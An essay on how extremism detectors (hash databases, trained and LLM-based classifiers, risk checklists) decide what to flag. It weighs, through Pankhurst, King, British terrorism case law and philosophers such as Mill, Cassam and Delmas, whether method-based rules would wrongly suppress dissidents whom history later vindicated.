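# Extremism classifiers and dissidents later vindicated by history

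## How extremism detectors decide what to flag

An extremism classifier is a program that scores text, images, video or a person's record for signs of extremism or radicalisation, which is roughly the process by which someone comes to hold extremist views or support violence. Social media companies run these programs on users' posts, and researchers have built versions that score people instead. When a score passes a set level, the program flags the item or person. A moderator may then review it, the company may delete the post or close the account, and serious cases may be reported to the police.

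Extremism detectors look for resemblance to violent movements, and some movements that most people now admire resembled those in many ways. Opponents called the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the American civil rights activists extremists, and some members of those movements used force. Later generations came to accept their central demands. People disagree about whether that history should change how software treats militant protest today, and part of the disagreement depends on how the software works.

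On 17 October 1912 Emmeline Pankhurst spoke at the Royal Albert Hall in London. She led the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), the militant wing of the British campaign for women's votes. According to the transcript in Speaking While Female's *Be Militant* (1912), she told the audience, "Those of you who can break windows — break them", and near the end declared, "I incite this meeting to rebellion." She also promised that the WSPU would never recklessly endanger human life, and said it targeted property because governments care about property more. Hansard (1912), the record of Parliament, shows that four days later one MP asked the Home Secretary how the police would protect shopkeepers, and another asked whether the government would prosecute.

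Now suppose Pankhurst posts the speech on Facebook. Under the *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderators remove posts that coordinate, threaten, support or admit to vandalism. Users may still show vandalism in the context of a protest, and may even speak well of vandalism that other people committed. These exceptions don't cover Pankhurst's speech, because she asks people to break windows. It is less clear whether the speech violates Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy, which deals mainly with death and injury, because she disclaimed both. On a plain reading, the call to break windows is enough for Meta to remove the speech, but a person or an automated system has to notice it first.

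### Four kinds of detector

Hash matching finds copies of material already identified. The best-known shared system belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation with 39 member platforms at the end of 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the process. A company that finds a terrorist video converts the file into a hash, a number that identifies the video but cannot be used to reconstruct it. If the video fits GIFCT's categories, the company adds the hash to a shared database, without any data about the user. Another member computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with the database. If the hashes match, that member's system sends the upload to a human reviewer, and the company applies its own rules. Adding a hash does not automatically remove content from other members' platforms.

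The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, covering about 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos. About 92% of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour. Glorification of terrorist acts accounts for three quarters of those labels, and imminent credible threats for 2%.

At first the companies limited their shared database to images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL, the Islamic State group. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged in a review that this scope excluded the tract a gunman posted before killing 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, although white supremacists were circulating such manifestos. GIFCT has since adopted criteria based on behaviour that now cover manifestos.

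A hash matcher would have missed Pankhurst's speech the night she gave it, because no database held it yet. Once a company had hashed a film of the speech, every later upload of that film would match, whether a follower or a historian posted it, because a hash doesn't record context. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a separate list of 213,512 hashed items, which it checks using both manual and machine classification. It acknowledges that context often determines whether such material breaks a rule.

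Trained classifiers can score material that nobody has seen before. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) traces them back to plain lists of banned words. Later, people labelled a large set of messages, and a program worked out how strongly each word predicted the label. These programs did reasonably well but handled negation poorly. Because they averaged over words, they scored "is not an idiot" much like "is an idiot". The sentence in which Pankhurst rules out endangering human life would cause the same problem, since it has much the same vocabulary as a threat to it. Since about 2018, developers have instead started with a language model that has already processed an enormous amount of text and can represent whole sentences, then trained it on the labelled examples. They train video classifiers the same way, using frames and sound.

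A large language model can also flag posts using a written policy, with no labelled examples. The operator gives it the policy and a post and asks whether the post breaks the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger one scored 46.3% on a test that required it to apply several policies at once and match the correct label on every one. The scoring was strict, the test covered content moderation in general rather than extremism, and newer models probably do better. Two limitations that OpenAI lists matter more here. A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. The reasoning model is also slow and expensive to run, so for its own internal version OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content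 to assess. In such a system, a model that can follow Pankhurst's distinction between property and life would assess her speech only if a cruder classifier had already selected it.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported in March 2026 that Meta had also begun testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules, and that it would cut back on the outside firms whose staff review content by hand.

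Risk checklists apply to people. Traditionally, a trained assessor goes through a list of indicators for a named person and arrives at a level of concern. Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) automated something close to this in *Unifying the Extremes*. They measured how similar each of a person's posts was to each of 89 statements from 12 psychological questionnaires, then reduced the results to 11 traits. They used these to try to predict which Reddit users would join incel forums, communities of self-described involuntary celibates where misogyny is common. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random future joiner above a random non-joiner, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC was a little over 0.6 ten months before joining and rose to about 0.9 in the last three or four months.

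That is a respectable result, but it concerns joining a forum, and most people who join a forum never attack anyone. The questionnaires also measure different things. One covers the likelihood of violent behaviour, another the propensity for radical action, and two more radical left-wing and radical right-wing views. Pankhurst would presumably have scored low on some of these and very high on others, so the outcome would depend on which ones the designers included.

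### From a definition to a consequence

Before anyone can train or prompt a detector, someone has to define what it should flag. Definitions can be method-based, covering means such as violence or threats, or belief-based, covering the ideas people hold. Official definitions and company rules include both kinds, sometimes in the same document. Under its *Dangerous organisations and individuals* policy, Meta judges groups by their behaviour, above all their ties to violence, but it also bans four ideologies outright (Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism) because it considers them inherently tied to violence and exclusion. Meta also places groups that the United States government designates as foreign terrorist organisations in its strictest tier, so those designations affect what users in other countries may praise.

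The two sorts of definition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same speaker. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) uses "extremism" for ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. Following earlier work, it uses "radical content" for texts that express a radical perspective "in opposition to a political, social, or religious system". Pankhurst's speech is hard to fit under the first definition but clearly fits the second, as would nearly any campaign for a new right.

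Some rules consider both the method a post mentions and the political cause it names. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) reported, from internal documents, that Meta now treats a post as a potential violation if it contains the word "antifa", short for antifascism, together with a "content-level threat signal". These signals include bringing a weapon to an event, but also references to vandalism or to historical violence. The change followed an executive order of September 2025 in which President Trump designated antifa a domestic terrorist organisation. The Intercept is openly hostile to the policy, and its worry that Meta could restrict comparisons with the Second World War is based on the rule's wording, not on known removals. Still, the rule lets a political word turn an otherwise acceptable mention of vandalism into a possible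 offence, as the word "suffragette" would have done in a 1912 version.

Definitions based on methods also leave political questions open, such as how directly words have to lead to a deed. In February 1913 a bomb damaged a house being built for the politician David Lloyd George, and prosecutors charged Pankhurst with inciting the attack. According to Pankhurst's *My own story* (1914), the judge asked whether the jury could convict her for urging property damage in general, even if she had not counselled this attack, and the prosecutor said yes. A policy writer defining "incitement" also has to decide whether it covers general calls for damage or only calls for a specific attack.

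*Pathways to Radicalisation* (Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work on radicalisation in language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and found no agreed definition. Researchers disagree even about what kind of thing radicalisation is. Social scientists tend to study group identity and grievance, political scientists study political violence and how states respond to it, and psychologists study the individual's path. Computer scientists often leave the definition implicit and let the data supply it. Most of the tasks in the literature fit one community or ideology at one moment. Talat and colleagues want researchers to stop hunting for "radicalising posts" and instead track how a person changes over time. Their review is a position paper, and it shares four authors with *IYKYK*, so the two are not independent evidence. However, readers can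 check the varied task definitions it lists.

De Kock and colleagues used a dataset with 2,650 annotated examples in each of English and French. Its labels cover six levels of radicalisation, from neutral, through the expression of radical views, to a call for action against others. An annotator could defend labelling Pankhurst's speech as either an expression of radical views or a call for action, depending on whether attacking shop windows counts as action against others. Other researchers have taken a shortcut. Talat and colleagues describe one dataset that consists of content from users whom Twitter had sanctioned for involvement with extremist movements. A program trained on that dataset learns to reproduce the platform's past decisions, including any bad ones.

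Training then adjusts the program until it separates the harmful pile from the harmless pile, and it can use any difference between them. Suppose the harmful pile holds WSPU speeches. The program has to detect militancy if the harmless pile holds speeches by suffragists who kept to petitions. But if that pile holds newspaper columns about trade and the weather, the program can separate the two by whether a text mentions votes for women, even if nobody on the project has an opinion about suffrage.

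The finished program gives a new item a score, say 0.83, which measures how much the item resembles the examples that people labelled as harmful, not the probability that someone will get hurt. The score also depends on how much text the program receives. If it receives only the line about windows, the score can't reflect the promise about human life in the paragraph before it.

Someone also sets the threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. With a lower threshold, the system flags more incitement but also more innocent speech, so whoever sets it has to judge whether missing incitement or flagging innocent speech is worse.

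Meta's policy is to remove a post that mentions a banned group if moderators cannot tell what the user meant, which leaves it to users to make their intent clear. Meta has said that people will still make the most serious decisions, including "appeals of account disablement or reports to law enforcement", according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. RTÉ quoted the company as saying that AI "doesn't replace human judgment".

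Human judgement is political too. In 1912 Pankhurst complained that the government had left the leaders of Ulster at liberty after they incited armed rebellion, and she dared it to arrest her first. An MP made the same comparison in the Commons. Someone can choose to enforce a rule against only one of two speakers who broke it, and better scoring would not prevent that.

### Measuring the errors

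Researchers measure how well a classifier works by comparing its flags with human labels. The invented counts below describe a classifier that has scanned 10,000 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless posts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Suppose a program scans 10,000 posts, of which 200 are extremist, and flags 160 of those 200 along with 98 harmless posts. The base rate is the share of all scanned posts that are extremist, here 2%. Recall is the share of extremist posts that the program flags, here 80%. The 40 extremist posts it misses are false negatives. The 98 harmless posts it flags are false positives, and the false-positive rate is their share of all 9,800 harmless posts, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are extremist, here 160 of 258, or 62%.

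People often confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that get flagged, with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. In this example, the program wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, but almost four in ten of its flags are wrong because harmless posts greatly outnumber extremist ones. Precision drops further when extremist posts are rarer.

Many papers combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, their harmonic mean, which is about 70% for this table. De Kock and colleagues asked general-purpose language models from 2024 to decide whether a given word was in-group slang on an extremist forum. The best F1 was 80.0% for an incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront, a white supremacist one. When the researchers added sample posts to the prompt, most models found more of the slang but also mislabelled more ordinary words as slang, so recall rose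 and precision fell, a change that F1 alone can hide.

### Factual errors and rule errors

All of these measures take the labels as given, and so they miss one sort of mistake entirely.

A factual error is a flag that is wrong by the system's own rule. For example, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations allows news reporting and gives "Breaking news: Al-Shabab claimed responsibility for the attack in Somalia" as a sample headline. A classifier makes a factual error if it flags that headline as support for al-Shabab, a Somali jihadist group. Everyone can agree that the flag is wrong, including the people who wrote the rule, and a better model or a quick appeal would fix it.

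A rule error occurs when a program correctly applies a rule that itself prohibits a legitimate cause or act. Unlike a factual error, it is always open to moral argument. For example, Pankhurst called on people to break windows, and Meta forbids urging vandalism, so a program that flagged her would be working as intended. Anyone who thinks the flag was a mistake has to argue that the rule should allow her call. Many people would reply that it should not, and that it is right to flag a call to smash shopkeepers' windows whatever the cause.

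Companies sometimes admit to errors in the rules themselves. The Intercept (2023) obtained an internal memo in which Meta conceded that its blanket ban on praise for listed groups and people "also removes social and political discourse". The moderators who deleted that discourse had applied the policy correctly, and Meta announced a narrower definition of praise.

Whether a flag counts as an error depends on the post's context as well as its words, and on how the company writes its rules. An archive that posts Pankhurst's speech today is informing people about history, which Meta's exception for awareness-raising presumably covers, so flagging it would be a factual error. But if a company decides to remove references whose intent is unclear, removing an innocent but badly captioned post about a banned group becomes correct under its rules and no longer appears in the error statistics.

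If 30 of the 160 successful flags in the table were speeches like Pankhurst's, the table would count them as correct. Somebody who regards them as legitimate protest would relabel them as harmless, and precision would fall from 62% to 50% without any change in the software. Better technology cannot close that gap, because a more accurate model would apply the same rule and flag more speeches like hers. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* records a remark from its author's discussions that a human censor might use judgement and refuse to censor, but a machine will not.

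## The case for judging methods and ignoring the cause

On one view, a program that flags Pankhurst's speech makes no error, because she told a crowd to break windows. A detector, like a court, should assess whether someone threatens or promotes violence or destruction, not whether women deserved the vote. People who hold this view accept that their rule will sometimes flag a speaker whom later generations admire.

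People who judge only methods don't have to pretend that all causes are equally good. The clearest British statement of the principle is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v F* (2007). The judges acknowledged that the world now honours as freedom fighters many people it once called terrorists, and that statues in many countries commemorate them. They still refused to make an exception for a just cause.

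One reason was concern for the victims. The judges quoted Gandhi, who asked what difference it makes to the dead and the orphaned whether destruction comes in the name of totalitarianism or liberty. A shopkeeper whose windows were smashed could ask something similar. The judges also saw no reason why Libyans should have less protection than Belgians from attacks planned in Britain.

Equal treatment matters to speakers too, and Pankhurst relied on it when she complained about the leaders of Ulster. If the government could decide who may incite by judging the merits of their cause, it could have answered that Ulster's cause was better.

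With a rule about methods, people also know in advance what they may say. They can work out that a call to burn down a building will break the rule, but they can't predict which causes a given moderator or jury will find just. If a company's rules depended on the cause, the staff who write policy would have to judge causes, and they could burden the ones they dislike as well as exempt the ones they like. Meta's stricter rule for posts that contain the word "antifa" is one such burden.

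Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. In the House of Lords' *R v Jones* (2006), Lord Hoffmann considered protesters who tried to obstruct military bases because they believed the Iraq war was a crime. He quoted a Scottish judge's remark that people who set their own opinions above everyone else's may be intelligent and of blameless character, but "they might not." Hoffmann concluded that a court should not judge a protester as if she were the only sheriff in a Western, because she lived in a democracy with police and courts and had to leave the use of force to them.

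### How British terrorism law applies the principle

Britain's Terrorism Act puts its definition of terrorism in its opening part, *Part I Introductory* (2000). The definition has three components:

- Someone takes or threatens action that involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers another person's life, seriously risks public health or safety, or aims to seriously disrupt an electronic system.
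- The aim is to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or part of it.
- The purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

If the action involves firearms or explosives, prosecutors don't need to show the second component. The third component requires that the action be meant to advance a cause, so a robber who threatens a cashier for money is not a terrorist. But the definition doesn't distinguish good causes from bad ones.

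The defendant in *R v F* was a Libyan who had received asylum in Britain in 2003. Prosecutors charged him with possessing documents useful to terrorists. One was a handwritten plan for removing Colonel Gaddafi from power, which prosecutors called a blueprint for a terrorist cell. His lawyers pointed out that the plan's targets were Gaddafi, the secret police and the army, and that it called for sparing civilians and foreigners. They argued that the Act's reference to influencing "the government" covers only governments that represent their people.

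The judges rejected the argument that the Act protected only democratic governments. "Terrorism is terrorism, whatever the motives of the perpetrators," they wrote. The Act's wording contained no such limit, and adding one would have required juries to decide which governments were democratic enough to deserve protection. Even people living under a tyrant might not welcome terrorist violence. The prosecution had also asked whether an exemption for attacks on tyrannies would cover a group that planned to replace one tyranny with another.

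But the Court of Appeal also said the jury would have to acquit if the documents might have done no more than condemn the regime, however strongly. A method-based detector has to make the same distinction, allowing furious criticism of a government but flagging a plan to attack it.

The same definition troubled Britain's Supreme Court six years later. Mohammed Gul had posted videos that praised attacks on coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of the videos also showed attacks on civilians. Gul disagreed with attacking civilians but argued that those fighting the troops were defending their country against invasion. He was serving a five-year sentence when his appeal failed. In *R v Gul*, Lords Neuberger and Judge (2013) wrote for all seven justices that the definition was as broad as its wording suggested and might even cover rebels whom the British government supported against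 a foreign regime.

The justices called this meaning of terrorism "concerningly wide". The prosecution had argued that its breadth was not a concern because a senior prosecutor must consent before a terrorism case goes ahead. The justices found that answer "intrinsically unattractive" because it let an official decide what was effectively a crime and left citizens unable to tell whether the authorities would treat their actions as innocent or seriously criminal. They worried even more about the powers to stop, search and detain people that depend on the same definition. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, had described the definition as "absurdly" broad in some cases, although he also found that officials mostly used their discretion responsibly. The justices said they would welcome a narrower definition if it still protected the public.

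Overly broad rules are a serious problem for the argument from predictability. When a rule covers far more than anyone wants to punish, officials have to choose which of the people who break it to punish, and their view of the cause can influence the choice. In September 2026, Green made that complaint in *Why holding a placard is terrorism, disruption in a balaclava is not* about police who arrested people for holding placards in support of Palestine Action, a banned protest group, but did not arrest masked men who blocked roads in Dover.

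People who favour neutrality can reply that the rule should be narrower. Anderson cited Canada and South Africa, whose definitions exclude acts that international law permits in armed conflict. That exception still concerns methods, because the laws of war bind both sides whatever their cause.

Narrow rules can also miss extremist material. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that many moderation rules concentrate on obvious slogans, weapons, attack planning and direct incitement, and that extremist material made with AI often falls below those thresholds. Anyone who wants to judge methods alone has to accept missing some of this material or start scoring ideas.

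### Cassam's and Berger's definitions

Extremism is a looser notion than terrorism, and someone can be an extremist without planning an attack. In *What is extremism?* (2024), the philosopher Quassim Cassam distinguishes three kinds of extremist. Ideological extremists hold views at one end of a spectrum, such as left to right, pacifist to pro-violence, or liberal to authoritarian. Methods extremists use or endorse extreme methods, typically violence. Psychological extremists are hostile to compromise, preoccupied with purity and prone to conspiracy thinking. Cassam concedes that who counts as an ideological extremist depends on the period, and that people might once have included the suffragettes and the opponents of slavery.

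A designer who wanted a cause-neutral detector might look only for extremism of method and drop the other two kinds, but Cassam would object. *Replies to Elizabeth Frazer and Daniel Gordon* argues that nobody can tell whether a method is extreme from its own qualities alone. Cruelty explains why burning a captured pilot alive was extreme, but Tudor England regarded beheading as the humane option, and the IRA prisoner Bobby Sands used an extreme method that was not obviously cruel when he starved himself to death. Context therefore has to count, and for Cassam that includes whether the cause is just. In Cassam's view, people who use necessary, proportionate and discriminating violence in a just cause are not necessarily extremists. *Extremism is a state of mind* (Cassam 2021) clears Nelson Mandela and the German officers who tried to kill Hitler.

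Rik Peels, another scholar of extremism, objected that researchers could then not classify a group without first deciding whether its cause was just. Cassam answered that "extremist" is a political label regardless, and that social scientists study child abuse even though "harm to a child" is a moral notion. This reply works better for scholars than for moderators. People widely agree on what harms a child, but people who report each other's posts usually disagree about whose cause is just. Scholars who misjudge a cause can also expect others to rebut them, whereas a moderator may have removed the posts that would have pointed out the mistake.

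J. M. Berger's *Extremism* (2018) tries to avoid the question of justice. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks and discrimination to genocide. Because the need for it must be unconditional, a war can fall outside the definition, but a genocidal war falls inside it. Governments can be extremist too. Berger gives the example of the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South, and discusses ICE, the United States immigration enforcement agency, in the same terms in *Anatomy of Extremism* (The MIT Press Reader).

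A hypothetical campaigner wants to abolish private ownership of land. He has refused every compromise for twenty years, and he tells his followers never to harm a landlord or damage a fence. British terrorism law doesn't cover him. He isn't an extremist under Berger's definition either, because it doesn't count differing over values as extremism. He would become one if he came to think that his side could win only by persecuting landlords. Under Cassam's scheme he is probably an ideological extremist, and his refusal to compromise is one mark of a psychological extremist, but he isn't a methods extremist.

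A woman who burns down an empty house at night to win the vote for people who lack it commits terrorism under the British definition, if the damage is serious and she means to influence the government. Cassam would first ask whether the fire was necessary and proportionate. If it was, she may not be a methods extremist, but she doesn't fit comfortably among Cassam's "radicals" either, because Cassam describes radicalism as involving no commitment to violence.

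Berger's definition probably doesn't cover a militant suffragette, because she would stop once the vote was won. The suffragettes' record supports this reading. Gearty's *The Suffragette Movement and Civil Liberties* recounts that Pankhurst called a truce in 1910–11 and that nearly all suffragette militancy ended when war broke out in 1914. But the same reasoning would exempt a bomber with a negotiable demand, while the definition would cover a law-abiding campaigner who demands the deportation of every follower of a religion. The definition identifies a kind of hatred, so a company that used it would still need a separate rule against arson.

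### Damage to property and danger to life

The British definition of terrorism lists serious damage to property alongside serious violence against a person. Pankhurst insisted that the two are different, and many people who dislike her methods would agree that smashing a window is nothing like killing someone. Victoria Tecca (2026) calls the definition "one-size-fits-all" in *What would a good definition of terrorism look like?*, written for the campaign group Liberty, and notes that hundreds of powers and offences depend on it.

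But a neutral rule could treat a threat to life as far worse than a threat to break a window, with separate labels and thresholds for each, without taking any view on votes for women. Meta already covers vandalism and death threats in different policies. Even Lord Hoffmann, who had little sympathy for direct action, thought there was much to be said for reading "force" in one criminal statute as force against people, since offences against property had their own rules on justification. The objection is therefore a good one to the way Parliament wrote the Act, but not to the principle of ignoring the cause.

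There is also a case for treating some attacks on property severely, because an arsonist can't be certain that a house is empty, and firefighters have to go in. This argument applies to fires and bombs but not to broken shop windows. The definition doesn't specify how much damage is "serious".

### People without a vote

Lord Hoffmann's argument depends on an assumption that did not hold for Pankhurst. He wrote that a citizen who dislikes the law must campaign for Parliament to change it, and that courts should judge protesters "in the context of a functioning state" with a democratic process. Women in 1912 could not vote for Parliament, so it was circular to tell them to use their vote to obtain one. According to Gearty, a quarter of a million women had signed a petition in 1894, and the Commons passed motions for women's suffrage year after year, but the motions came to nothing because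 no government backed them. The courts had refused in 1868 to interpret the existing law as giving women the vote.

I think most defenders of the neutral rule would concede that this weakens the duty to obey the law, but they can still point out that the shopkeeper whose window is broken did not write the electoral law.

They can also say that people without a vote still have other means, such as public meetings, strikes and peaceful law-breaking. Cassam holds that non-violent methods have usually worked better than violent ones. Gearty gives a more mixed verdict on the suffragettes, arguing that breaking the law was vital to establishing them as a moral force but that their later violence was counter-productive. Gearty also finds it hard to believe that polite requests would ever have succeeded, and notes that the truce achieved little. Gearty's account makes a reasonable case for unlawful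 protest by people without a vote, but a much weaker one for arson.

A rule could exempt people who are excluded from the vote. Their exclusion is easier to check than the justice of their cause, because the electoral law states who may vote. But the exemption would cover everyone who lives under a dictatorship, including people who want to set up another one, as the prosecution argued in *R v F*.

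The courts have considered the cause later, when they decide the punishment. Hoffmann wrote that civil disobedience has a "long and honourable history" in Britain and named the suffragettes as lawbreakers whom history had vindicated. He described an understanding in which protesters keep the damage in proportion and accept the penalty, and magistrates take their motives into account. Some suffragettes planted bombs, which makes them an awkward example of proportionate protest.

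The 1912 trial of Pankhurst and two colleagues shows how a court can judge guilt separately from motive. The judge told the jury that criminal law deals with intentions and not motives, and the jury convicted all three of conspiring to incite window-breaking. The jurors then asked for "the utmost clemency" because the defendants' motives were "undoubtedly pure". The judge imposed nine months without privileges, but after a public outcry the Home Secretary moved all three to the most lenient class of imprisonment.

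In software, this would mean the program flags Pankhurst for her words, and a person then considers her motives before deciding what happens to her post or account. This can't work if the program deletes posts as soon as it flags them.

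## The case that extremism labels protect the existing order

Critics of extremism labels doubt that a rule about methods can be as neutral as it sounds. On their view, people call someone an extremist because that person stands far from accepted opinion. Accepted opinion is sometimes badly wrong, so software that automates the label will flag moral reformers until they win. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Dissent Has Always Been ‘Extremism’*, written after English counter-terrorism police listed the climate group Extinction Rebellion as extremist and then backed down, claims that the groups police call extremist have only their defiance of established power in common. That is a campaign group's view of police motives, but the argument works even if everyone involved means well:

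1. An extremism classifier measures how far a statement or act departs from what most people, or the people in charge, currently accept.
2. Some of what they accept is seriously wrong, and few of them have noticed.
3. People who attack such a wrong early on depart a long way from accepted opinion, and some of them break the law as well.
4. So the classifier will flag some people who are right.
5. Flagging people makes it harder for others to hear them, which delays the correction of the wrong.
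6. So extremism classifiers help to keep serious wrongs in place.

### Accepted opinion as the yardstick

The first premise is almost trivially true of definitions based on belief. Cassam defines ideological extremists by their position at one end of a spectrum, and the views found there change over time. Definitions based on method are harder for the critics to challenge, because smashing a window is the same act whatever the majority thinks about votes for women.

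Critics called Martin Luther King an extremist even though he rejected violence. In 1963 eight clergymen criticised his campaign of marches and sit-ins against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) wrote that the label disappointed him at first, since he stood between black people who had adjusted to segregation and black nationalists who came close to advocating violence. He then accepted it, arguing that Jesus, Martin Luther, Lincoln and Jefferson were extremists too, and that what matters is whether someone is an extremist for love or for hate. His argument implies that extremists are far from accepted opinion but not necessarily wrong.

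King also criticized judging people only by their methods. He was "gravely disappointed" with white moderates who shared his goal but objected to his methods and cared more about order than justice. He pointed out that the police chief in Albany, Georgia, had been fairly nonviolent in public while using that restraint to preserve segregation. A detector for threats and vandalism would not flag a courteous arrest for parading without a permit. People who defend an existing order seldom need to call for vandalism, because the police will enforce their rules. A neutrally worded rule about methods therefore mainly restricts challengers. An ordinary rule against inciting vandalism has this problem, but Berger's definition avoids it by counting the segregation laws themselves as extremist.

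In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the same imbalance in complaints about tone. He wrote that people who want to ban invective and sarcasm only want to ban their use against the prevailing opinion, and that the same language earns praise for "honest zeal" when used in its defence. An annotator with this bias might label a furious suffragette as hostile and a furious editorial against her as commentary, and a classifier trained on those labels would reproduce the bias.

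So the first premise holds for classifiers that score ideas and holds only partly for those that score methods.

### How likely is an unseen wrong?

Mill argued that ages are no more infallible than individuals, since every age has held opinions that later ones found absurd. His most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a gentle and learned man who persecuted Christians because he believed their religion would break up society. Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgement all the time, for instance when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that we can justifiably rely on an opinion when people have had every chance to refute it and have failed, but not assume it is true in order to stop them from refuting it. A company that deletes the objections to a view therefore loses some of its grounds for confidence in that view.

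Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to think that Western societies are committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. The inductive reason is that nearly every past society did so, usually while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but still crucified people and kept slaves.

The other reason is that small chances of error add up. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of 15 independent beliefs, such as that the prison system is not a moral catastrophe and that the treatment of farm animals is not one either. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%, so that person should think it more likely than not that at least one is false.

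The answer depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Williams notes that some errors exclude each other, which makes at least one error more likely. For example, a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if all 15 beliefs rest on the same moral reasoning, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of any error could be as low as 5%. Williams also assumes that morality is more than whatever a society happens to accept. Readers who share that assumption will find the second premise hard to deny, mostly because of the historical record and less because of the 46%.

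### Most fringe views are not ahead of their time

Defenders of extremism detection can accept all of this and still reply that most people with despised opinions are wrong. Williams's argument helps them, because he stresses that a society can err in opposite directions. If opponents of abortion are right, the United States has been tolerating the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what matters, the catastrophe may be the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year. If neither fetuses nor animals count morally, society may be wronging the women it pressures into raising children after accidental pregnancies.

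If an anti-abortion campaigner and an animal rights campaigner each posted that the country permits mass murder and that decent people must blockade the building where it happens, a classifier would probably give the two posts similar scores. A moderator can't use Williams's argument to determine whether either campaigner is right, so the argument gives little reason to trust any particular person whom a classifier flags. King didn't treat extremism as proof of being right either, since he wrote that two of the three men crucified on Calvary were extremists for immorality.

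This reply defeats any proposal to exempt promising reformers, since nobody can reliably pick them out. It is a much weaker objection to Mill, who never assumed that dissenters are usually right. He thought that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that even a wholly true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. His argument protects both campaigners' opinions, including the mistaken one.

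It may not protect their calls for a blockade. In 1858 the British government prosecuted people for circulating the doctrine that it is lawful to kill a tyrant. Mill thought people should be free to discuss that doctrine, but he allowed punishment for instigating a specific killing if an act followed and was probably connected to the words. Even then, he thought only the government under attack could rightly punish attacks on its own existence. By that standard, only Libya could rightly punish a plan to overthrow Gaddafi, and Britain should not have prosecuted the refugee in *R v F* over it.

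Mill's test depends on whether anyone has acted on a speech, so a classifier can't apply it when the speech is posted. If the same test governed calls to break windows, a platform could punish Pankhurst after a follower threw a stone, but could not block her speech in advance. Shopkeepers would understandably want the speech blocked before anyone broke their windows.

### Reformers who break the law

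In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that principled lawbreaking is sometimes justified, and sometimes a duty, even when it is covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. She calls such lawbreaking "uncivil" disobedience. Philosophers have usually followed John Rawls in describing civil disobedience as public, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept their punishment.

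In *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas starts from four familiar reasons for obeying the law: a duty to support just institutions, fairness to others who do their share, a duty to rescue people in dire need, and the ties of membership in a political community. She argues that under serious injustice, these reasons can favour disobedience instead. The duty of rescue, for example, may require someone to shelter migrants illegally. According to a Rutgers review of the book, Delmas never makes the connection between the old duties and the new ones precise.

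Sympathisers often describe the suffragettes as practising civil disobedience, to make them seem respectable. In *Uncivil Disobedience*, Delmas thinks it better to admit that women who smashed windows, cut telegraph wires and burned post boxes were uncivil, and to defend them anyway. On this account, a classifier that labelled Pankhurst's speech a call for uncivil protest would be correct, but a moderator would be wrong to treat the label as proof that the protest was unjustified.

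In NUPR's 2019 interview *All About Incivility*, Delmas says that justified uncivil disobedience requires a worthwhile cause and proportionate means. She insists on protecting people's lives and bodies, and rejects punching Nazis. Her example of unjustified uncivil disobedience is the Ku Klux Klan. But she defends the black patrol groups in the segregated South that displayed guns, often illegally, to signal that they would meet white supremacist violence with violence.

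Out of context, a warning from one of those patrols reads as an armed threat. A neutral rule could exempt self-defence, but to apply that exemption, a moderator would have to know that the local police refused to protect black residents and in many places joined the attacks on them, and the police would have been a poor source for that information.

In a review of *A Duty to Resist*, Little objects that Delmas does not consider injustices that become obvious only in hindsight, which are the ones that worry Williams. A moderator who must judge a cause worthwhile before excusing its methods will excuse the supporters of causes that moderators already accept. Delmas supports the third premise by showing that a person can be right and break the law, but her test won't help anyone recognise that person early.

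### Human censors had the same fault

The argument matters much less if flagged speakers lose nothing. Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always defeats persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He also thought mild penalties could suppress opinions. In the England of his day, the law seldom punished people for voicing unpopular opinions, but fear of social stigma kept them quiet. Deleting a post is also a mild penalty, but it may discourage other people from writing one. A flag that only sends a post to a reviewer, who then clears it, should do far less harm, so the fifth premise depends on what a company does with its flags.

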